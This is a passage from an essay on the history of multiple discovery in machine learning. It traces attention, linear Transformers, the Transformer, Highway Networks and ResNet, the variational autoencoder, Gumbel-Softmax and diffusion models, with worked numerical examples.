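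weight(u) = α × exp(−β(κ − u)²)

Here κ is the centre of the window, β sets how narrow it is and α how much it counts, and the network computes all three as it writes. If κ is 3 and the other two are 1, the third letter gets a weight of 1, the letters next to it 0.37 and those two places away 0.02. The network receives the sum of the letters multiplied by their weights. Graves added several such windows together.

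This is already a weighted sum whose weights the network learns to control. One small difference is that the weights need not add up to one. More importantly, the network picks a place in the text without comparing its own state to the text there, and the window can only move forward. In the first version of their paper, Bahdanau and his colleagues call Graves's window "a similar approach" and explain that moving in one direction is a severe limitation in translation, where words often change order.

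| Paper | First posted | How it weights each position | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graves's handwriting paper | August 2013 | by distance from a window that moves forward | weighted sum of letters |
| Bahdanau and colleagues | 1 September 2014 | softmax of scores from a small network | weighted average of word vectors |
| Weston and colleagues | 15 October 2014 | 1 for the best match, 0 for the rest | one stored sentence at a time |
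| Graves and colleagues | 20 October 2014 | softmax of similarity to a key, with optional shifts | weighted average of memory rows |

Bahdanau's account comes from an email he wrote about eight years after the work, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in December 2024. Bahdanau joined Yoshua Bengio's laboratory as an intern and worked on translation with Kyunghyun Cho, though he doubted that anyone should cram a sequence of words into one vector. Once he had a PhD offer, he felt free to try an alternative. His first idea was to move one cursor through the English and another through the French, and add up the probabilities of all the paths they could take. Cho recognized this as equivalent to Graves's earlier RNN transducer. Bahdanau thinks he may then have read the handwriting paper too, but the approach looked wrong for translation.

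He had five weeks of the internship left, too few to build the cursors properly. He tried moving both at the same pace, which partly worked. Then he thought of letting the decoder learn where to put its cursor in the English. He says the idea came partly from translation exercises at school, when his eyes went back and forth between the two texts. He wrote the search as a softmax followed by an average, and it worked the first time.

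Graves, who had invented the transducer, also started with it. He reports in the handwriting paper that his preliminary experiments with it were not encouraging and that he replaced it with the soft window. Both men therefore ran into trouble with the same model and ended up with a soft weighting of positions.

Bahdanau says his discovery was independent of the other two 2014 papers, and the dates of the published work support him. It is a little harder to establish that the Neural Turing Machine paper was independent of his. It doesn't cite the Montreal paper, but it does cite a Google translation paper that came out slightly later, so its authors were following the subject. But seven weeks is very little time to design such a system, test it on five tasks and write it up, and Graves had an excellent starting point of his own. Most likely, the two discoveries were independent of each other,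 but neither was independent of the 2013 window. This is good evidence that scoring positions by their content was a short step for anyone who had the soft window and a problem with no fixed order, but much weaker evidence that the window itself was due in 2013.

### Was it nearly obvious?

In the email, Bahdanau also says he thinks someone would have found attention soon even if he, Graves and the others had not been working in the field. He calls it the natural way to make flexible connections in a network, and says its discovery depended on GPUs becoming fast enough for people to take deep learning seriously.

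The speed of events supports him. Bahdanau and his colleagues described neural translation as a family of methods that had appeared only that year, and they already had a remedy for its main weakness. On this evidence, a good solution followed a clear statement of the problem within months.

Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google had the same problem and were better equipped, but they did not find attention. They kept the single vector, used a much larger network on eight GPUs and fed in the source sentence backwards, which made the network easier to train. Their results were good enough that they had no urgent reason to look for another method. Bahdanau recalls that his own system ran on one GPU and that his group rushed to publish because they knew Google was ahead. He attributes the discovery to necessity. If he is right, a shortage of compute helped to produce the idea, which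 is evidence against any forecast that assumes more compute always brings ideas sooner.

Bahdanau is also partly right about GPUs. Training took about 110 hours on one card. A card ten times slower would have needed a month and a half, and one a hundred times slower well over a year, so nobody could have shown attention working on translation at this scale much before fast GPUs. But finding the idea did not require translation. One version of the Neural Turing Machine learned to copy sequences with 17,162 weights, fewer than NETtalk had in the mid-1980s. Copying takes a lot of computation for a network that small, because it runs many steps for every example and accesses its whole memory at each one, but somebody with an ordinary computer and some patience could probably have tried it years earlier. GPUs mostly helped by making neural networks worth working on, which brought more people to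 the field, and this is close to what Bahdanau says.

It is also unclear how obvious the idea was to Bahdanau at the time. By his own account, he tried two clumsier designs first. He wrote the email after attention had become the basis of the whole field, when it must have been difficult to remember not having thought of it. The email contains at least one small memory error. Bahdanau recalls that Bengio added the word "attention" to the paper's conclusion in one of the last revisions, but in the version they posted on 1 September, the word appears in the description of the decoder and not in the conclusion. That error is trivial, but whether he had read the handwriting paper before his breakthrough is the same kind of detail and matters much more.

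### Fast weights in 1991

Schmidhuber, who has also disputed the credit for backpropagation, says that a system he published in 1991 was already a kind of Transformer, the attention-based design that now dominates language modelling. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) gives the full argument, much of which is algebra that anyone can check.

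The 1991 system has two networks. A "slow" network learns by gradient descent in the usual way. While it reads a sequence, it continually changes the weights of a second, "fast" network, which therefore serves as a short-term memory. For each input, the slow network produces two vectors, now known as a key k and a value v. It multiplies every number in one by every number in the other and adds the resulting grid to the fast weights:

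new W = old W + v kᵀ

To read the memory, the fast network multiplies its weights by another vector, q, and outputs W q.

Now take attention and remove the softmax. Each stored value v gets a weight equal to the plain product of its key with a query q, the vector that represents what the network is looking for. The output is the sum of the weighted values, and moving the brackets gives

v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + … = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …) q = W q

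The expression in brackets is exactly the grid of fast weights, so attention without softmax and the 1991 memory perform the same calculation, organized differently. Researchers introduced Transformers of this type in 2020 and called them "linear Transformers" because their computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, while that of ordinary attention grows with the square of the length.

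Unlike the 1991 system, linear Transformers divide by a total so that the weights behave like an average. They also compute a separate query, whereas the 1991 fast network used the current input as q. The older scheme was broader in other respects. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021) point out in *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* that the fast network could have any structure, while existing linear Transformers use a single layer.

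The missing softmax is the most important difference because it affects how much the memory can hold. If the memory stores the value 3 under the key (1, 0) and the value 7 under the key (0, 1), the fast weights are (3, 7), and the query (1, 0) correctly returns 3. Storing the value 10 under a third key, (0.6, 0.8), changes the weights to (9, 15), and the same query then returns 9. A memory with two-number keys can hold only two items without interference, and Schlag and colleagues derive the general form of this limit for linear attention. Softmax attention keeps all three pairs separately. If the network multiplies its scores by a large enough number, nearly all the weight goes to the first pair and the query returns almost exactly 3.

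Schmidhuber's claim is therefore sound for linear Transformers, apart from differences in the normalization and the query, but it doesn't make him an earlier discoverer of what Bahdanau and Graves found. The 1991 work provided an important component, a trainable memory that can be searched by content, but it lacked the softmax that lets a network cleanly pick one word out of fifty.

If the people who introduced linear attention in 2020 did not draw on the older work, they rediscovered it after twenty-nine years. Few people seem to have had the 1991 papers in mind in between. The first version of *Memory Networks* has seven references, none of them to Schmidhuber, and only the later version cites his work from the early 1990s as a previous attempt at a network with memory. A plausible reason for the long gap is that a substitute for softmax attention that needs less computation isn't very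 useful until people are using softmax attention on texts long enough to require too much computation.

### Was the Transformer due in 2017?

For three years after 2014, attention was mostly an accessory to recurrent networks. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, took the recurrent network out. In their Transformer, the words of a sentence use attention on one another, an arrangement called self-attention. Each word's vector yields a query, a key and a value through three trained multiplications. The network compares each word's query with the keys of all the words, and the word receives a weighted average of their values:

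output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for the whole sentence, and d is the length of a key. Longer keys tend to produce larger scores, which would make softmax put nearly all the weight on one word and shrink the derivatives, so the formula divides the scores by √d. The network runs this calculation several times in parallel, in units called heads. Each head has its own trained multiplications, so one can capture grammar, say, while another links a pronoun to what it refers to. A small feedforward network then processes each word's vector separately. These steps repeat in every layer, and residual connections add each layer's input to its output.

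The Transformer's main gain was speed. A recurrent network can't process the fiftieth word until it has finished the forty-ninth. Self-attention on fifty words needs 2,500 scores per head in each layer, but no score depends on another, so a GPU can compute them together. *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing*, a survey from August 2017, already identified the one-word-at-a-time encoder as the bottleneck that the Transformer removed. Vaswani and his colleagues trained their best English-to-French system in three and a half days on eight GPUs and reported a BLEU score of 41.8, compared with 28.5 for Bahdanau's system on the 2014 test. For English to German they scored 28.4, more than two points above the best earlier results, including those from combined models. The link between hardware and idea is closer here than for the attention of 2014, because the design's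 main advantage is that it suits GPUs so well.

Most of the parts existed by then. *End-to-End Memory Networks* stacked several rounds of soft attention in 2015 and matched recurrent networks at predicting text. But each round updated only the question, or whatever stood in its place, and the stored words never exchanged information. In January 2016, Jianpeng Cheng, Li Dong and Mirella Lapata in Edinburgh let a recurrent network use attention on the words it had already read. That June, Ankur Parikh and three colleagues at Google used attention and small feedforward networks, without recurrence, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In March 2017, Zhouhan Lin, Bengio and others used self-attention to represent a sentence as several vectors instead of one.

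The Transformer's designers mainly contributed the decision to use self-attention alone to mix information between words, in both the encoder and the decoder, and the engineering that made this work. For example, a weighted average stays the same when the words change places, so they had to add a position signal to each word's vector. They also had to make a deep stack of these layers train reliably. They showed the result on a hard task that people cared about, which no earlier paper on self-attention had done for a design of this kind.

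Bahdanau thought attention nearly obvious, but he admits in his email that he had not foreseen it as the basic operation of a network. For about three years, the many people who used attention every day did not see that next step either. As soon as Bahdanau read the Transformer paper, he told his colleagues that recurrent networks were dead.

No second group is known to have built an attention-only translation system at about the same time. That is weak evidence either way, because anyone who was close would have read the Transformer paper in June 2017 and stopped. More informative evidence comes from a group at Facebook, which in May 2017 published a fast translation system that also had no recurrence. It combined attention with convolutions, which process each word together with a few of its neighbours. At least two large laboratories saw the need to stop processing words one at a time,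 and they met it with different designs.

A fast, parallel model that used a good deal of attention was therefore almost certain by 2018, since Facebook already had one. It is much less clear how long the field would have taken to build a model made of little else. Convolutions worked well, and people could have kept improving them for years before the advantage of pure attention, which grew with model size, became hard to miss. The nearest earlier system without recurrence came from Parikh's group at Google, and one of its four authors, Jakob Uszkoreit, also co-wrote the Transformer paper. Since even the closest thing to an independent discovery involved one of the same people, a delay of several years without the Transformer group seems quite possible.

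## Residual connections in 2015 and their earlier forms

The Transformer's designers did not invent its residual connections. They took them from image recognition, where two groups published closely related versions in 2015. Both groups wanted to train networks with a hundred layers or more, and both found that they could do it if each layer was able to pass its input along unchanged. They disagree about how to divide the credit. The later paper calls the earlier one "concurrent", although seven months separate them, and Schmidhuber, who co-wrote the earlier one, traces the idea back to a student thesis from 1991. The credit is worth having, because the later paper had become the most cited scientific article of the century by 2025, according to Schmidhuber (2025), in *Who invented deep residual learning?*

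### Why signals fade in deep networks

Backpropagation finds how the error depends on an early layer by multiplying the rates of change of all the layers after it. In a network with one unit per layer, each layer contributes a single factor. If every factor is 0.9, only about 0.003% of the signal is left after 100 layers. If every factor is 0.99, about 37% is left, and if every factor is exactly 1, the signal doesn't shrink. Factors above 1 cause the opposite problem, and a factor of 1.1 at each of 100 layers makes the signal nearly 14,000 times larger.

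Researchers call these problems vanishing and exploding gradients. When the gradient vanishes, the early layers barely change at each training step. A factor of 0.9 is high for the sigmoid units of the 1980s. The slope of a sigmoid is never more than 0.25, so with weights of 1, ten layers shrink the gradient to less than a millionth of its original size.

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output:

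y = x + F(x)

Here F is what the layer would ordinarily compute. The layer's factor is now 1 + F′(x), where F′ is the slope of F. Suppose that slope is between −0.01 and 0.01. Without the added input, 100 such layers would shrink the signal to practically nothing. Adding the input puts every factor between 0.99 and 1.01, so the signal ends up between 37% and 270% of its original size, which gradient descent can easily work with.

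### A thesis from 1991 and a memory cell

Sepp Hochreiter identified the vanishing gradient problem in 1991, in a German diploma thesis that Schmidhuber supervised in Munich. He was studying recurrent networks, which are very deep when unrolled over a long sequence. People who worked on them therefore met the problem long before anyone had much reason to build a feedforward network that deep. Bengio and two colleagues published their own analysis of the problem in 1994. If they had not heard of the thesis, the diagnosis was itself a rediscovery.

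Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's remedy was long short-term memory, or LSTM, which they described in a 1995 technical report and a 1997 journal article. An LSTM unit has a memory cell c, which it updates by addition:

new c = old c + i × g

The network computes new content g and an input gate i, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of g enters the cell. A second gate controls how much of the cell's content reaches the rest of the network. The old content carries over with a weight of exactly 1, so the signal along the cell doesn't fade, no matter how many steps it crosses.

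A cell that only adds can't clear out old information. In 1999 Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins put a third gate, the forget gate f, on the old content:

new c = f × old c + i × g

If the forget gate f stays at 0.9 for 100 steps, the signal shrinks to about 0.003% of its original size. But the network learns when to forget, and Gers and his colleagues suggested initializing the gates so that the cell mostly keeps what it has early in training.

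### Highway Networks and ResNet

On 3 May 2015, *Highway Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015) applied this mechanism to ordinary feedforward networks, with layers in place of time steps. In a longer paper from July, *Training Very Deep Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015), the researchers explain that they began with something close to a complete LSTM block and then simplified it heavily. On 10 December, four researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing published an even simpler design, the residual network or ResNet, in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015).

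| | Highway layer | ResNet block |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | y = H(x)·T(x) + x·C(x) | y = F(x) + x |
| Weight on the new calculation | T(x), which the network learns | always 1 |
| Weight on the input | C(x), which the network learns | always 1 |
| Extra weights to train | yes, for the gates | none |

H and F both stand for the ordinary calculation of one or more layers. If both gates are fully open (T = C = 1), the highway equation becomes y = H(x) + x, which is the ResNet equation.

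In the networks they trained, Srivastava and his colleagues set C = 1 − T for simplicity, so opening one gate closes the other. When T is 1 the layer is an ordinary layer, and when T is 0 it copies its input. ResNet, in which both gates equal 1, is therefore a special case of the general equation they wrote down, but not of the version they tested.

The tested version is still closer to ResNet than it looks. Rearranging its equation gives

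y = x + T(x)·(H(x) − x)

If x is 10, H is 4 and T is 0.1, both forms give 9.4. Like a residual layer, a highway layer adds a correction to its input, but the correction can cancel the input entirely. Kaiming He and colleagues treat this as the main difference between the designs, because their own shortcuts always pass the input through unchanged.

### What the two groups showed

Srivastava and colleagues compared plain and highway networks of 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers on handwritten digits. They gave both kinds about 5,000 weights per layer and tried 100 random combinations of training settings for each. The plain networks performed much worse as depth increased, while the highway networks' performance hardly declined. At 100 layers, the best highway network's training error was more than a hundred times lower than the best plain network's.

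They also tested whether the extra layers did anything by forcing one layer at a time in a trained 50-layer network to copy its input. On the digits, disabling any one of about thirty layers had almost no effect. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of small photographs in 100 categories, disabling any one of the first 40 or so layers made the results noticeably worse.

The Microsoft group worked on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Their plain 18-layer network got 27.94% of the validation images wrong, and their plain 34-layer network did slightly worse, at 28.54%. Overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples, couldn't explain this, because the deeper network was also worse on the training images. A 34-layer network could match the 18-layer one by copying its layers and having the other sixteen pass their input through unchanged, but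 gradient descent failed to find that solution or anything as good.

Residual connections make it easy for a layer to pass its input through unchanged, because training only has to push the weights in F towards zero. When the group added the shortcuts, the error of the 34-layer network fell to 25.03%, while that of the 18-layer network barely changed, at 27.88%. The shortcuts added no weights to train, so extra capacity can't explain the improvement.

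The group then trained a 152-layer network. The usual measure on ImageNet is top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses. The 152-layer network had a top-5 error of 4.49% on the validation images, and a combination of six networks got 3.57% on the test images and won the 2015 competition. The best result the year before was about 6.7%. The 152-layer network needed 11.3 billion multiply-and-add operations per image, compared with 19.6 billion for VGG-19, a 19-layer network from 2014. However, on CIFAR-10, a small ten-category dataset, a network with 1,202 layers trained without trouble but had more test errors than one with 110, probably because it overfitted.

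ResNet may not have solved the problem Hochreiter had described. Kaiming He and colleagues argue that vanishing gradients probably did not cause the plain network's failure, because they had used batch normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a network during training, and had checked that the gradients were a healthy size. But a few months later, in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), the same four researchers explained the success of their shortcuts largely in terms of gradients. In a stack of residual blocks, the final output is the first input plus the sum of all the corrections. The derivative of the output with respect to that input therefore contains a 1 that no layer can shrink, and the gradient vanishes only if the other terms add up to about −1.

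Later experiments suggest that this explanation is incomplete. According to *ResNets Are Deeper Than You Think* (2025), residual networks still beat plain ones after researchers remove the gradient problems from both. The shortcut that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed to keep gradients from vanishing may have a second benefit that nobody was looking for in 1997.

### Whether the gates matter

The Highway Networks and ResNet groups disagree about whether their designs are the same idea. The answer depends on how much removing the gates improved the network, which they also dispute.

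In their 2016 paper, He and colleagues trained 110-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of shortcut. Plain addition gave 6.61% error. Highway-style gates gave 8.70% at best, and more than 20% when the gates were poorly initialized. The researchers attribute the higher error to repeated multiplication. Their network had 54 blocks, so if each shortcut passes on half of its input, less than 10⁻¹⁶ of the signal gets through by the direct route. But when they gated only the shortcut and started the gates almost fully open, the error was 6.91%, nearly as low as with no gate.

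Srivastava, writing as flukeskywalker, rejects the comparison in *Weighted Skip Connections are Not Harmful for Deep Nets*. He argues that it contained design mistakes and provides code for retesting gated networks. Some recent evidence also suggests that a weight of exactly 1 isn't always best. *Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning* (2026) describes image models whose shortcuts get weaker in deeper layers. A simple classifier using the features learned by one of these models reached 72.7% accuracy on ImageNet, up from 67.8% with ordinary shortcuts.

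Outsiders tend to see ResNet and Highway Networks as two versions of one idea. Fleuret presents ResNet as a simplification of Highway Networks in his lecture slides *Residual networks*, and that seems about right. The main step in both was to let information cross many layers without being transformed at each one. ResNet had fewer weights and no gates to set up, which probably helped it spread, but researchers could already train a 100-layer network with the highway design.

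### Seven months apart

Schmidhuber objects to the word "concurrent" because Highway Networks came out seven months before ResNet. He is right about the dates, and seven months is a long time in this field. Highway Networks was freely available online from May and also appeared at a workshop in Lille that summer. The Microsoft group had ample opportunity to read it, so ResNet does not qualify as a simultaneous discovery.

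Kaiming He and colleagues had certainly read the work on Highway Networks by December 2015. They cite both Highway papers, use the first as evidence that plain networks get worse with depth, and compare their results on CIFAR-10 with those of Highway Networks. They also follow the second paper's format for reporting repeated runs. They cite LSTM only as the source of the gates. For vanishing gradients, they cite Bengio's 1994 paper and a later one Bengio co-wrote, not Hochreiter's thesis.

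None of this shows when the Microsoft group had the idea. The group also cites an earlier paper by two of its members that reports the trouble with deep plain networks, so it had noticed the problem independently. Microsoft's announcement of the competition results doesn't date the breakthrough, but it describes months of trial and error before the group arrived at residual networks. It quotes one of the group's leaders, Jian Sun, as saying "We even didn't believe this single idea could be so significant". This account is consistent with independent discovery, but also with the group trying many things, including a highway network with its gates removed, and being surprised by how well one of them worked.

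The group's competition slides, *Deep Residual Learning* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), suggest a different origin for the idea. The related-work slide omits Highway Networks and lists older methods that store or solve for the difference from a reference point, such as ways of compressing image descriptions and of solving differential equations. The researchers may have started from these methods, or they may have noticed the similarity afterwards.

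Srivastava and colleagues, in turn, used a method for choosing a network's starting weights that the same four Microsoft researchers had published in February 2015. That paper reported a 4.94% error on ImageNet, which Microsoft promoted as the first result to beat an estimated human error of 5.1%. The two groups were working on the same obstacle with some of the same tools, and at least one was reading the other's work before either had published a solution.

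ResNet is therefore a doubtful multiple. It might be a rediscovery, or a good simplification of something its authors had read. A third group's work makes it a little more likely that the step was easy to take. In July 2015 Nal Kalchbrenner, Ivo Danihelka and Alex Graves published Grid LSTM, which Srivastava and colleagues describe as a similar model inspired by LSTM. LSTM is an obvious common cause of the two gated designs, and Graves had used it for years. The similarity between the designs is evidence that LSTM's mechanism was easy to carry over to deep networks by 2015, but it is very little evidence about whether someone else would have invented LSTM in the 1990s.

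### Shortcuts in 1962 and 1988

Connections that skip layers are much older than the residual networks of 2015. Rosenblatt's 1962 book describes a perceptron with such connections, and in 1988 Kevin Lang and Michael Witbrock trained a small network in which every layer fed all the later ones. If any connection that skips a layer counts as a residual connection, the idea is about as old as neural networks.

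Rosenblatt's shortcuts didn't do the same job as residual connections. He had no method for passing derivatives back through several layers, so he had no vanishing gradients to fix. Lang and Witbrock came closer, because they used backpropagation and gave the error signal a shorter path back. But their shortcuts multiplied the input by weights that started out random and changed with training, instead of copying it.

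In 2016, when the Microsoft group replaced the plain copies in their 110-layer network with trained connections, the error rose from 6.61% to 12.22%. In a 34-layer network, trained shortcuts had worked slightly better than plain ones. The advantage of copying the input exactly shows up only at great depth, so Lang and Witbrock could not have discovered it with their network of only a few layers. Their idea was related, but someone who knew their paper in 2014 would still have needed to learn that shortcuts should copy the input exactly.

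### What had changed by 2015

LSTM had an additive memory in 1997, and any researcher who knew that an unrolled recurrent network is a deep feedforward one could have tried additive connections between layers. That step took eighteen years, and three changes in the meantime might explain the delay.

GPUs are the most obvious input. No one could have trained 152 layers on over a million photographs without them, and even in 2016 a 200-layer ResNet took about three weeks to train on eight GPUs. But the experiment on handwritten digits was far smaller. A 100-layer network with 5,000 weights per layer has half a million weights, and a hundred passes through the 60,000 training digits take very roughly 20 trillion arithmetic operations. A desktop computer from about 2005, doing a billion operations a second, could have finished this in five or six hours. Researchers therefore probably didn't need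 the hardware of 2015 to discover that residual connections worked, though they did need it for the demonstration that made them famous.

Better starting weights and batch normalization also helped, by getting plain networks with tens of layers to start learning. Only then could the Microsoft group see that adding more layers made results worse. But Srivastava and colleagues found that highway networks trained well from various starting weights, as long as the gates began mostly set to copy the input forward. Normalization therefore did more to expose the problem than to make this solution possible.

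The third change was that deeper networks had begun to perform better. The winning ImageNet entry of 2012 had eight layers and a top-5 error of 16.4%. In 2014 the two leading networks had 19 and 22 layers, and errors of 7.3% and 6.7%. Before those results, few people had a reason to want a hundred-layer network, so solving its problems would have had no obvious use. The papers describing the 2014 networks appeared in September of that year, and Highway Networks followed eight months later.

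That speed favours the view that ideas follow their inputs, provided that a reason to want the idea counts as an input. This reason is a stronger candidate than the smooth neuron that backpropagation needed, because it was visible beforehand. Anyone following the ImageNet results at the end of 2014 could see that the winning networks were getting deeper, and could reasonably have expected several groups to work on whatever stopped them from going deeper still.

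## Generative modelling methods published by several groups within weeks

Generative modelling is the part of machine learning that produces new images, sounds or text resembling a set of examples. Some multiple discoveries in this field were published much closer together than Highway Networks and ResNet, which appeared seven months apart. Two groups published the variational autoencoder 27 days apart, in December 2013 and January 2014. In November 2016, two groups published a version of its main trick that works for discrete choices, one day apart. In the autumn of 2022, three groups published what most people now call flow matching within 29 days. The dates are when the papers first appeared on arXiv, a public server where researchers post papers, often before a conference has accepted them.

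The researchers generally describe one another's work as independent or concurrent, and there is little reason to doubt them. But they drew on many of the same recent papers, and conference deadlines probably made the publication dates closer together than the discoveries were.

### The variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder looks at an image and outputs a mean μ and a scale σ for each of a small set of hidden numbers. The program draws each hidden number at random from a bell curve with that mean and scale, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from the draws. Training rewards accurate rebuilding. It also penalizes the encoder for straying from a standard bell curve with mean 0 and scale 1:

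penalty = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

The penalty is zero for the standard normal curve and about 0.82 when μ is 1 and σ is 0.5. It keeps the hidden numbers close to ordinary random noise, so feeding such noise to the decoder later can produce a plausible new image.

The random draw in the middle is an obstacle to backpropagation. To improve the encoder, the program needs to know how the error would change if μ changed, and a random draw has no obvious derivative. The reparameterization trick is to write the draw as

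z = μ + σ × ε

where ε comes from a fixed bell curve with mean 0 and scale 1. All the randomness is now in ε, which doesn't depend on the encoder, and z changes smoothly with μ and σ. If ε is 0.3, raising μ by 0.1 raises z by 0.1, and raising σ by 0.1 raises z by 0.03.

An older method multiplied the error by a measure of how much more likely the draw would become if μ rose. Its estimates are right on average but very noisy. Suppose the error is z², μ is 2 and σ is 1, so the correct derivative with respect to μ is 4. If ε is 0.3, then z is 2.3. The trick gives 2 × 2.3 = 4.6, while the older method gives 2.3² × 0.3, or about 1.6. Both average 4 over many draws, but the older method needs about 22 times as many draws to be equally accurate, and its disadvantage grows with the number of hidden numbers.

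Kingma and Welling, at the University of Amsterdam, presented this design in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* on 20 December 2013. Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra, at DeepMind in London, posted *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* on 16 January 2014. Their model could have several layers of random numbers, but it had the same kind of encoder and used the same trick to train it, so someone who had one paper would have gained little from the other.

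In the final version of their paper, Kingma and Welling write that the DeepMind work "was developed independently of ours", and Rezende and colleagues describe the two approaches as simultaneous. The dates support them, since the papers appeared 27 days apart, which is very little time to derive, test and write up such a method. In *The Concrete Distribution* (2016), Maddison, Mnih and Teh also credit Michalis Titsias and Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla with introducing the trick independently in 2014.

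The trick was older than any of these papers. Rezende and colleagues trace the formulas behind it to theorems that Robert Price published in 1958 and G. Bonnet in 1964. Manfred Opper and Cédric Archambeau used the formulas in 2009, and Alex Graves applied them to neural networks in 2011. Kingma and Welling also cite a 2013 paper by Tim Salimans and David Knowles that used a similar reparameterization. The encoder wasn't new either. In 1995 Hinton and three colleagues trained one network to infer hidden numbers and another to generate data from them, but they had to optimize two objectives that did not combine into a single one. The Amsterdam and London groups both found a good way to combine the trick with an encoder.

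A lack of computing power probably didn't delay these methods. Kingma and Welling needed 20 to 40 minutes per million training examples on an ordinary processor running at about 40 billion operations a second. A desktop computer from about 2005, running at a billion operations a second, would have needed roughly a day. A more likely explanation is the return of interest in neural networks, along with a 2012 paper by David Blei, Michael Jordan and John Paisley about reducing the noise in the older estimates, which both groups cite.

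An October 2013 paper by Daan Wierstra and his DeepMind colleagues Andriy Mnih and Karol Gregor also links them. It describes an autoencoder with binary hidden variables. Kingma and Welling's final version cites it, and Wierstra went on to co-write the January paper. A few weeks after that, Mnih and Gregor followed with *Neural Variational Inference and Learning in Belief Networks* (2014), which also trained an encoder jointly with the generating model. Several people had clearly decided that this was the right problem, although many of them worked at DeepMind.

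### Concrete and Gumbel-Softmax

The reparameterization trick works for bell curves, but not for a choice between separate options, such as which digit to draw. Statisticians had a method, the Gumbel-Max trick, for putting the randomness of such a choice into noise from a fixed distribution. A program adds a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each option's probability, then picks the option with the highest total. This selects each option with exactly its original probability.

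Picking the highest total is a hard choice, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, as with Widrow's all-or-nothing units. The 2016 solution was to replace the hard choice with a softmax, much as attention does:

weightₖ = exp((log pₖ + gₖ)/τ) / (exp((log p₁ + g₁)/τ) + exp((log p₂ + g₂)/τ) + …)

Here pₖ is the probability of option k, gₖ is its noise, and τ is the temperature, which controls how soft the choice is. Suppose three options have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and noise values 0.1, 1.2 and 0.3. The second option has the highest value of log pₖ + gₖ. Its weight is 0.55 at a temperature of 1, against 0.30 and 0.15 for the first and third, and rises to 0.997 at a temperature of 0.1. Lower temperatures bring the weights closer to a choice of one option but make the derivatives noisier.

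Maddison and colleagues, at DeepMind and Oxford, posted this formula on 2 November 2016 and called the result the Concrete distribution. The next day, a group led from Google Brain posted the same formula in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) and called it the Gumbel-Softmax. The two equations differ only in their choice of letters, so this is a closer match than any among the attention papers.

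The groups used the formula somewhat differently. Maddison and colleagues adjusted the training objective to suit the softened choices, which kept it mathematically valid. Jang and colleagues didn't, but they added a variant that makes a hard choice on the forward pass and uses the soft derivative on the backward pass. They found that with 100 categories their method trained 9.9 times as fast as one that works through every category. Maddison and colleagues' method generally beat a leading alternative in nonlinear models of images but lost to it in linear ones.

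Each paper credits the other group, but the connections between the groups are unusually easy to see. For the Gumbel-Max step, Jang and colleagues cite a 2014 paper that Maddison co-wrote. Shixiang Gu of the Gumbel-Softmax group and Andriy Mnih of the Concrete group had worked together on *MuProp* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2016), an earlier attempt to train networks with discrete choices. Both groups tested their method on the same task, predicting the bottom half of a handwritten digit from the top half. Google's parent company owned both laboratories. These connections weaken the case as evidence of inevitability, though they don't suggest copying.

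The delay before November 2016 is harder to explain. The Gumbel-Max trick dates to 1959 work in psychology, and machine learning researchers were using it by 2011. The reparameterization trick was prominent from the start of 2014. Many people were working on the problem, but nobody combined the two tricks in a published paper for almost three years. One DeepMind team came close in 2016 by putting Gaussian noise, instead of Gumbel noise, through a softmax.

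Software may account for part of the delay. Maddison and colleagues emphasize programs that compute derivatives automatically, such as Theano and TensorFlow. With these, a researcher who could write a random step as a smooth function of fixed noise no longer had to work out derivatives by hand. That made this approach more attractive than the alternatives, but Theano was already available when the variational autoencoder appeared.

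### Diffusion models from 2015 to 2020

Flow matching grew out of diffusion models, which many leading image generators used by 2022. To train a diffusion model, researchers add noise to pictures in small steps until nothing recognizable is left, and teach a network to remove the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and applies the network many times. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and three colleagues published the method in 2015, using ideas from thermodynamics. Part of the mathematics was older. A 1982 paper by Brian Anderson, which *Stochastic Interpolants* (2023) cites, had described how to run such a random process backwards.

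For the next few years, most attention went to generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which one network learns to produce examples that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. In 2019 Yang Song and Stefano Ermon reached a method closely related to diffusion from a different starting point. They trained a network to estimate the "score", the direction in which to change a noisy picture to make it more probable. Nobody can compute the correct score for real photographs, but Pascal Vincent had shown in 2011 that a network can learn to estimate it by being trained to point from each noisy example back towards the clean one it came from, because the errors average out.

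In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel simplified the training of diffusion models and produced images that competed with those of GANs. Later that year, Song, Sohl-Dickstein and others showed that the 2015 and 2019 methods were versions of one continuous process. They also showed that a process that adds no noise after the start would produce images with the same probabilities.

Diffusion models were therefore discovered in 2015 and demonstrated in about 2020. The 2019 work is a doubtful case of independent discovery, since its authors had four years to read the 2015 paper. No other group is known to have published a similar method in 2015.

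### Flow matching and its twins

Diffusion models were slow to use because generating one image could take hundreds of runs of the network. One alternative was the continuous normalizing flow, which Ricky Chen and three colleagues proposed in 2018. Its network outputs a velocity for every position and time, and a point that starts as noise follows these velocities until it becomes data. Flows can take simpler paths than diffusion. But the usual training method simulated the whole path at every training step and backpropagated through it, which took too much compute for large images. By 2022 the obvious goal was to train flows with as little compute as diffusion models.

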